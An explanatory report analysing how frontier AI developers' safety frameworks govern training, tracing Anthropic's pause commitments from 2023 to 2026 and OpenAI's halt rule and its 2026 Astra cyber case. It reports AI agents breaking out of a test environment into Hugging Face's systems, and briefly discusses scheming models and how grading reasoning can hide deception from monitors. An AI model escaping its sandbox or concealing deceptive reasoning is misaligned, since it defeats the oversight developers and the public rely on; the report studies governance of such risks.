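# What frontier AI developers' safety frameworks say about training

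## What counts as a provision about training

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are on the scale of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over an AI system. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the text in these documents covers testing a model's abilities, protecting it from theft and deciding whether to release it. Far less of it covers training, the process that gives a model its abilities and habits.

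### How the frameworks began

The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That company was Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original design. Anthropic paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels, and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

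In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish policies of this sort. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. GovAI says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on such frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements. All twelve had safeguards for release, eleven had measures against model theft, and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements is specifically about how a developer trains a model, but the one on release safeguards includes "model-level measures", which can involve training.

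Most of the frameworks work by capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in a dangerous field that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI has two, which it explains in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). "High" marks a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" marks one that could open routes without precedent. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development too. (Meta uses the word "critical" for the top of its own risk scale.)

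A company can cross a threshold without any immediate effect on training. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the pace it would see without much help from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Whether such a declaration affects training depends on the consequence the framework attaches to the threshold.

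The documents change often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's latest revision introduced a lower tier of thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to a note added in April 2026 to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
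| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as on METR's list | December 2025 (date of the list) |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | unnumbered | 30 June 2026 |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. The entry for Meta is based on METR's list, which is older than Meta's Muse models, so it is unclear whether the Frontier AI Framework or a successor governs them. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separate compliance frameworks for legal duties such as those under SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, calls its compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployments, in a list of complaints that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

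### From pretraining to release

A developer builds a large model in stages. In pretraining, it runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into output, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The model gets most of its knowledge at this stage. Next, in fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. The developer's employees usually start using the model before customers do.

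In practice, developers don't always follow this order. A company can train a released model further with RL and release the result, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This makes "development", a word the frameworks use often, ambiguous. Unless the developer names a stage, a promise to stop development might mean starting no new pretraining run, ending RL on an existing model, or stopping all work on the model.

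### Halt rules, methods and targets

A training-stage provision is a passage in a safety framework that specifies whether a developer may train a model, how the developer will train it, or what measured result the training must achieve.

Passages about whether training may happen are halt rules. Under a halt rule, training or further development stops, or may not continue, when a stated condition is met, such as a model crossing a capability threshold before the company has adequate safeguards ready.

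Other passages name a training method as a safeguard. Alignment training, unlike training that adds capability, aims to make a model's goals and conduct match what its developer intends. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, to protect against misuse. A model could refuse every request for a nerve-agent recipe and still pursue goals that its developer never intended. Researchers call this scheming if the model does it covertly while appearing to comply, and refusal training does not address it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) includes training to decline harmful requests as a guard against malicious use, and training against deception and sycophancy as a guard against loss of control.

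A developer can also set a target for a model's measured behaviour without specifying how to reach it. For example, it might promise to keep the model's dishonesty rate below a given figure on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will say things it does not believe. The dishonesty rate is the share of items on which the model lies. Such a target counts as a training-stage provision because training is the main way to reach it, though a developer might also lower the rate with well-chosen instructions to the finished model.

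The definition covers only written provisions, not decisions a company makes as it goes along. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". A delay of six weeks or more is significant in this industry and is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved that autumn, but it isn't a provision because it sets no rule for later models.

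### Cases near the line

Several common passages relate to training without clearly governing it. A useful test is whether a passage determines if a training run goes ahead, what goes into the run, or what the run must produce.

A capability test on a checkpoint does not count by itself as a provision about training, but it counts as part of a halt rule if a bad result stops the run. xAI applies its risk process to checkpoints during training "as appropriate". Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of improvements made since pretraining. These tests happen during training, but they only measure the model, and the run continues as before unless the developer has tied a consequence to the score.

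Protection of model weights is excluded for a similar reason, since it doesn't alter what the model learns. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers encrypt them and restrict access, and Anthropic has set up closed-off computing clusters for its most sensitive training runs, as Mathur reports. Such protection is relevant here only where a developer makes it a condition of training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. That passage counts as a halt rule, with security as part of its trigger.

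Refusal training counts because it changes the model's weights. xAI lists it alongside system prompts, which are standing instructions given to a finished model, and filters that screen queries on dangerous topics. The prompts and filters serve the same purpose as the training, but they don't count because a developer can add or remove them without changing the weights.

Filtering training data also counts. If a developer removes papers on engineering pathogens before pretraining, the model may never learn information that it would otherwise have to be trained to withhold from users. Reviewing the data does not count by itself. xAI includes reviews of training data in the information it gathers for a risk analysis, but these reviews don't commit it to removing any data.

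Anthropic's plan for logs is harder to classify. As part of its response to automated AI research, Anthropic intends to record all critical development activities and have AI search the records for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, the public document that shapes and defines its models. This would check training against a stated standard, which is more than most frameworks offer. But Anthropic sets no consequence for a run that fails the standard, so on balance the plan is monitoring rather than a training-stage provision.

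A rule on what graders may see during RL is the most technical case, and it clearly counts as a provision about training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of deception. If a grader also sees the reasoning and penalises suspicious passages, training may remove those passages without changing the behaviour. A ban on showing graders the reasoning would preserve more of its value as evidence. Such a ban adds no new method, but it constrains how the developer runs RL, so it belongs with the training methods.

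Of the rules this report excludes, those on internal use have the strongest case for inclusion. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low in a given setting. Flynn and colleagues extended this review from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the company's advanced thresholds for AI research. A model widely used inside a laboratory could influence how the laboratory trains the next one, a danger Anthropic's policy also identifies. Still, the review governs where a company may use an existing model and affects the training of its successor only indirectly.

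### Binding and specific

Provisions about training differ in how strongly they bind the developer and, separately, in how specifically they describe what it will do.

A provision is binding to the extent that its wording is firm, its trigger is clear, it has no easy exception, and someone other than the developer can enforce it. "Will" is firmer than "may", and "as appropriate" weakens either. Exceptions may appear far from the rule they qualify. For example, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to meet other conditions first. Internal review does not count as outside enforcement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling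 Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination.

A provision is specific to the extent that it names the training method, the stage, the measure of success and the consequence of failure. Exact wording makes small lapses visible. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, and the company later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", the delay would not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and it has since come to regard fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". That view has some merit, since a method that looks sensible today may be obsolete in two years, but less specific provisions give outsiders less to check.

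The scales overlap a little, because a numerical trigger makes a provision both clearer and more exact. But a provision can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a framework contained this invented clause:

> Once an outside auditor finds that a model has crossed the cyberattack threshold, the company must give the model adequate safety training. The regulator may enforce this duty in court.

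The clause is firmly worded and has no exception, the company doesn't control the trigger, and a public body can sue. But "adequate safety training" could mean a week of refusal training or a year of work on deception. The clause doesn't specify the stage at which the training must happen, how to measure its success, or what happens to the model if the training fails, so a company could comply and change almost nothing.

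A second invented clause has the opposite fault:

> During reinforcement learning, the company may, where practical, reward the model for admitting its own mistakes. It aims for an admission rate of 95 per cent on a published test, and would repeat the stage if the rate were lower.

The plan is specific enough for an outside researcher to know what to look for and how to measure it, but the company could drop the plan at any time without breaking a commitment.

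Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals that accompanies its policy, includes goals that are exact but optional. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a security testing goal to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic reported the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though under the policy it could have changed the goal or missed the date.

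## Anthropic's promise to pause training, from 2023 to 2026

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to stop training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a narrower one, to delay development in two situations that both depend on what its competitors are doing.

### The original promise

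In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling, or delay new releases, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined scaling as increasing the capabilities of AI systems, whether through more computing power or better algorithms. Under that definition, the promise covered any RL stage that made a model much more capable, as well as pretraining.

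Anthropic distinguished the risks of releasing a model from the risks of having one. Even if the company never sold access, someone could steal a model capable of helping to build weapons, or a model could escape during internal use. Anthropic called its protections against these risks containment measures, and it promised to pause training before a model's capabilities exceeded what those measures could handle.

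The next level at the time was ASL-3. A model would reach it if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous replication. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them, and that even a state would need to spend heavily to steal them. Anthropic also had to define its tests for ASL-4 before training. This last condition could halt training on its own. Anthropic dropped it in March 2025, saying it added unnecessary complexity.

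Anthropic described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so. The policy had a narrow exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it.

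Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it changed one of the triggers, so that signs of autonomous replication would lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards.

The exception also became broader. From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This applied only if the other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world, in which case Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.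 In version 2.2, the exception is in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy, where it was easy to miss. OpenAI has a similar exception.

### How a pause would have worked under version 2.2

Version 2.2, from May 2025, has the most detailed form of the original rule. Its Section 6.2 applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately.

Anthropic would begin with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve any measure that was quicker or simpler than the full standard if it gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If interim measures were not good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It thought such steps "should rarely be necessary".

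A separate rule covered models still in pretraining. Anthropic would track the new model's effective compute against that of the model that had triggered the ASL-3 security requirement. If the new model's effective compute equalled or exceeded the earlier model's, Anthropic would stop training until it had implemented the security standard and established that the standard was sufficient. Suppose a finished model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons while its successor was halfway through pretraining. Anthropic would have to stop training the successor once its effective compute matched the finished model's, even if nobody had yet found a dangerous ability in it.

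This rule was fairly demanding, because it had a numerical trigger and Anthropic promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. It was somewhat unclear whether interim security measures would be enough to restart training, since the rule on pretraining mentioned only the full standard. Anthropic left such ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

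The rule was also narrower than "pause training" suggests. Under another footnote, training could continue with ASL-3 security alone, even if the protections against misuse were not ready. That makes sense if the main danger during training is theft, but it does little about a model that acquires dangerous goals. Anthropic came closest to addressing this at its threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, where it promised an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

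By early 2026 Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections in place, so the promise to pause mattered mostly for higher capability thresholds. These covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic expected such models to require ASL-4 safeguards, including security against theft by states, and had promised to specify the safeguards before training any model that reached the thresholds. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the safeguards.

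### Making the promise depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions required security against state-backed thieves at the higher thresholds, but this version only recommends it. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It moved what remained of the halt rule to Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

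GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. The old policy started from a high level of safeguards, which Anthropic might lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors adopt stronger safeguards or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

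On 2 April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that Appendix A does not prevent the company from taking precautions, such as refraining from training a model, in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Anthropic also said it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer. It called the revision mostly a clarification, which seems right, because a company can stop its own work without a policy that allows it, and a promise to consider a pause has no trigger that an outsider could check.

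### The clauses of Appendix A

Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three scenarios, in the same words as version 3.0. In two of them, Anthropic promises delay, but only for "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

This threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the doubling of AI progress mentioned earlier occurs and meets two further conditions. The pace must be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, such that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

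Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold increase. Two such years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled only when a single year brings roughly that much, rather than an 18-fold increase.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be dramatically slower without them. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Because Appendix A uses the threshold to define "highly capable", each revision also changed when the company might have to delay training, although the appendix's wording stayed the same. Anthropic also does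 not explain how to use the acceleration test, which measures the pace of a whole field, to decide whether a particular model is "highly capable".

The **Anthropic in the lead** scenario applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The argument should follow Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which include security against state-backed attackers, controls that bind even the company's chief executive, and a case that either training has not given the models dangerous goals or they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

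The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead", a phrase the policy doesn't define. A lead could be measured in months, test scores or effective compute, and reasonable people could disagree about whether three months is significant. The commitment also requires clear evidence to begin, whereas a change in Anthropic's belief is enough to end it.

**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or that will soon have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can assess that level, and will delay development and deployment until it does.

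Under **general upleveling**, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could implement at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This applies to models of any capability, but the company says it will not necessarily delay development.

Suppose, then, that Anthropic has a highly capable model. Whether it has promised to delay depends on where its competitors stand:

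| Competitors | Promise of delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until Anthropic has a strong safety argument or stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, are careful | Yes, until Anthropic matches their level of risk reduction |
| At least one has such a model, or is close to one, and is careless | No |
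| Evidence unclear | No firm promise; Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies. Appendix A leaves the company free to continue when it is unsure about competitors, whereas uncertainty about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards and possibly a pause under version 2.2.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to proceed, and the officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means. But if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now explicitly approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. The trust is an outside body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. Their approval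 would matter most when a careless competitor is close, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay in that case.

Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review in other cases. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop a training run.

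### Applying the clauses to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's test results, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress due to AI, so the model did not cross the threshold by that measure.

Opus 5.5 could still have been highly capable if it were able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff. Anthropic's judgement of 9 November about its newest released model makes that very unlikely, because Opus 5.5 was either that model or an earlier one.

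If Opus 5.5 was not highly capable, Anthropic had no duty to bring its safeguards up to the level of careful competitors before continuing development. The model did not trigger the duty that comes with being in the lead either. The only commitment in Appendix A that could apply to Opus 5.5 itself was the upleveling commitment, for instance if a competitor had found a cheap and much better way to secure its weights, but that commitment let Anthropic keep training while it caught up.

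The lead scenario also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". This mattered on 10 November, when the company declared the threshold met in anticipation of future models. If those models were imminent, half of the condition was met, but Anthropic would have had to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop such a model. That evidence would be hard to get, because several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another.

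### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. In Anthropic's presentation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The overall level of catastrophic risk from AI depends on the actions of several developers, and what matters to society is the total.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
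3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A pause by one developer could therefore increase the total risk, and so an unconditional promise to pause could oblige a company to do harm.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't follow that one company's contribution is negligible. If Anthropic trains a dangerous model and someone steals it, the damage adds to whatever harm its competitors' models do. The second premise depends on how competitors respond to a pause. They might carry on as before or even speed up, but if the pausing company had been at the frontier, they would have one fewer rival to chase. GovAI adds that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have spurred action on the problem Anthropic describes.

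The third premise depends on how long the pause lasts and how much it covers. A company that stops training new models can still study its existing ones, at least until they are too outdated to learn from. But if the pause lasts several years, the company could lose revenue, staff and influence, and with them most of its ability to do safety research.

Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the risk of a catastrophe therefore depends on how much risk its training adds and how much its safety research and influence remove. If, for illustration, continued training adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe and the research and influence remove two, a pause that also ended the research and influence would raise the probability by one point. If they removed only half a point, the same pause would lower it by half a point. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Anthropic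 has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others keep advancing without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a conditional promise but doesn't settle which condition to use. Anthropic could have promised to pause unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was close. That would have avoided the harm the argument describes while keeping the burden of proof on the company. The exception in version 2.2 was already similar to this. Appendix A instead requires the evidence before Anthropic has any duty to delay.

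### Objections and replies

Critics object that Anthropic broke a promise people had understood as unconditional. In a GovAI assessment that represents their own views, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments as a result. They agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. They also point out that the exception for careless competitors made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

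Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, describes the old promises as "implied unilateral commitments" and acknowledges that the move away from them is the biggest change in the new policy. But "implied" understates the strength of the original text. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it committed to pause, with an exception only for an extreme emergency. Karnofsky's description fits the versions from October 2024 onwards better, because they had the broader exception. Even for those versions, though, Anthropic's own account is close to the critics' reading. Version 3.0 describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

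A more serious objection is that a promise constrains a company very little if the company can drop it shortly before having to keep it. A halt rule is valuable when the company would rather continue. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard, but it abandoned the general promise before it had to meet the much harder ASL-4 standard. GovAI argues that the old commitment made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that without it Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

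Anthropic replies that the old rule distorted its judgement, an argument Karnofsky has set out in detail. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive not to declare this, which could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky also argues that the highest security standards, which would be needed to protect weights from the most capable states, are not currently achievable. If so, the promise might have required a very long pause, which would have made the incentive even stronger.

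There is some evidence for this argument. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, less than nine months after it had made such a declaration much less burdensome. This is only one case, and the company had changed the threshold in the meantime, so it isn't strong evidence. The lighter burden also has a drawback, because a declaration that requires little of the company barely restrains it.

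GovAI considers three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in the company's view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures. GovAI prefers the third option. Its view of the update was negative at first but became more positive on closer reading, largely because of the new Risk Reports and safety goals. GovAI was less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

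That is a reasonable defence of being honest about a weak promise, but a less convincing one of what replaced it. GovAI itself suggests stronger commitments that would not have required Anthropic to halt alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a given level of capability. It also argues that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and it promises to advocate for them. GovAI objects that the company's efforts so far fall short of what its own reasoning implies.

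### The pause of summer 2026

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a setting in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, such as a simulated computer on which it writes and runs code. Anthropic therefore paused some training in the same year that it dropped its general promise to do so.

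Appendix A does not appear to have required the pause. Anthropic had not declared any model highly capable, so neither of the commitments to delay applied, and the upleveling commitment doesn't require a delay. The passage from version 3.1 fits the pause best, since Anthropic had written that it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the appendix. But Anthropic could have considered a pause and decided against it without breaking that commitment.

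Version 2.2 probably wouldn't have required the pause either. Its rule on training depended on a model's capabilities and the security of its weights, and Anthropic had already implemented the ASL-3 standard. Neither policy has a trigger for dangerous behavior by a model during training, such as attacking systems outside its environment. In Appendix A, evidence about a model's goals matters only after a delay has begun, as part of the argument for ending it.

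Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model, but no clause appears to have required that delay either. Anthropic could have presented it as a duty under Appendix A only by claiming that no competitor was close to a highly capable model, or that every competitor that was close had strong safety measures.

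## OpenAI's rule to halt development and its first test in 2026

OpenAI put a rule to halt development in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The first real case came in August 2026, when the company's tests suggested that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security, but it did not stop developing Astra altogether. When it resumed its largest training run, it had not published the Critical standard that the rule mentions.

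### The 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to give each model two ratings per category. The pre-mitigation rating came from testing the model without safeguards, including versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse. The post-mitigation rating came from repeating the tests with safeguards in place.

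Under the halt rule, OpenAI would develop a model further only if its post-mitigation risk was rated "high" or below. If a model reached critical pre-mitigation risk, or was forecast to, OpenAI promised to have enough safeguards in place by the time it reached that level to bring the risk back down to high. In the meantime, OpenAI could keep working to make the model safer, but it could make the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

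OpenAI illustrated the rule with a scenario that resembles the events of 2026. Its staff discover a better way of prompting models and expect a model in training to reach critical cyber risk within six months. The chief executive agrees with the forecast. OpenAI then stops training the model until tests show that its safeguards would keep the post-mitigation rating at high, and it improves its security against theft. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm that the safeguards work before any further development that would take the model to critical.

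OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities would not start tasks of critical risk unless someone explicitly told it to. It described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

### The 2025 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two ratings. Its High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A table lists "safeguard guidelines" for each threshold, and the guideline for Critical in all three categories is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

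The halt in the table ends when OpenAI specifies safeguards, which may be well before it builds them. If a model crossed the Critical threshold on a Monday and OpenAI adopted a standard on the Tuesday, the halt would end that Tuesday, even if the company needed six months to build what the standard describes. Whether training could continue would then depend on a separate sentence in section 4.2, which says that systems that reach Critical also need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development.

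If OpenAI followed both sentences strictly, the result would be close to the 2023 rule, because it would still need working safeguards before continuing. But the 2023 rule had a more definite test, since the same evaluations had to produce a rating of high or lower. Now OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High standard for the same reason, arguing that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk sounds like what any level of dangerous capability would require and so explains little about High in particular. OpenAI gives even less detail about Critical, since the table refers to appendices for the High standard but to none for a Critical standard.

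| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical pre-mitigation risk, reached or forecast | Critical capability |
| What stops | Work that makes that model more capable | "Further development", with no model named |
| What ends the halt | Safeguards that bring the risk down to high | A specification of safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Safety work in the meantime | Allowed | Not mentioned |

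OpenAI made the rule stricter in one respect. Under the 2023 definition of critical cyber risk, a model had to be able to find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "across all software projects". The 2025 definition required this only for many well-protected critical systems. (Under either definition, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal.) OpenAI later tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, which is reasonable evidence that it meets the 2025 definition but falls well short of showing that it could break into all software.

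### Careless rivals and a planned update

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are.

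This is narrower than the exception Anthropic had from 2024, which also applied when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. However, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival demands little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. Because section 4.3 concerns the level of safeguards, OpenAI could use it to lower the Critical standard but not to remove it. OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception for Astra. It did not acknowledge an adjustment in its posts about the model on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September 2026.

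In section 4.4, OpenAI required additional safeguards for any model that had reached Critical, or that it forecast would, whether or not it planned a release. It said it had no such models yet and expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt rule relied on this expectation, although OpenAI had not promised an update. The company had left the Critical standard unwritten in 2025, and the update was the obvious place to write it.

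### From the first warning to the release of Astra

In July 2026, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra, some of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually allowed this work to resume under tighter controls.

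On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue, and OpenAI described the measures as a way to do "further development of this model" safely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk.

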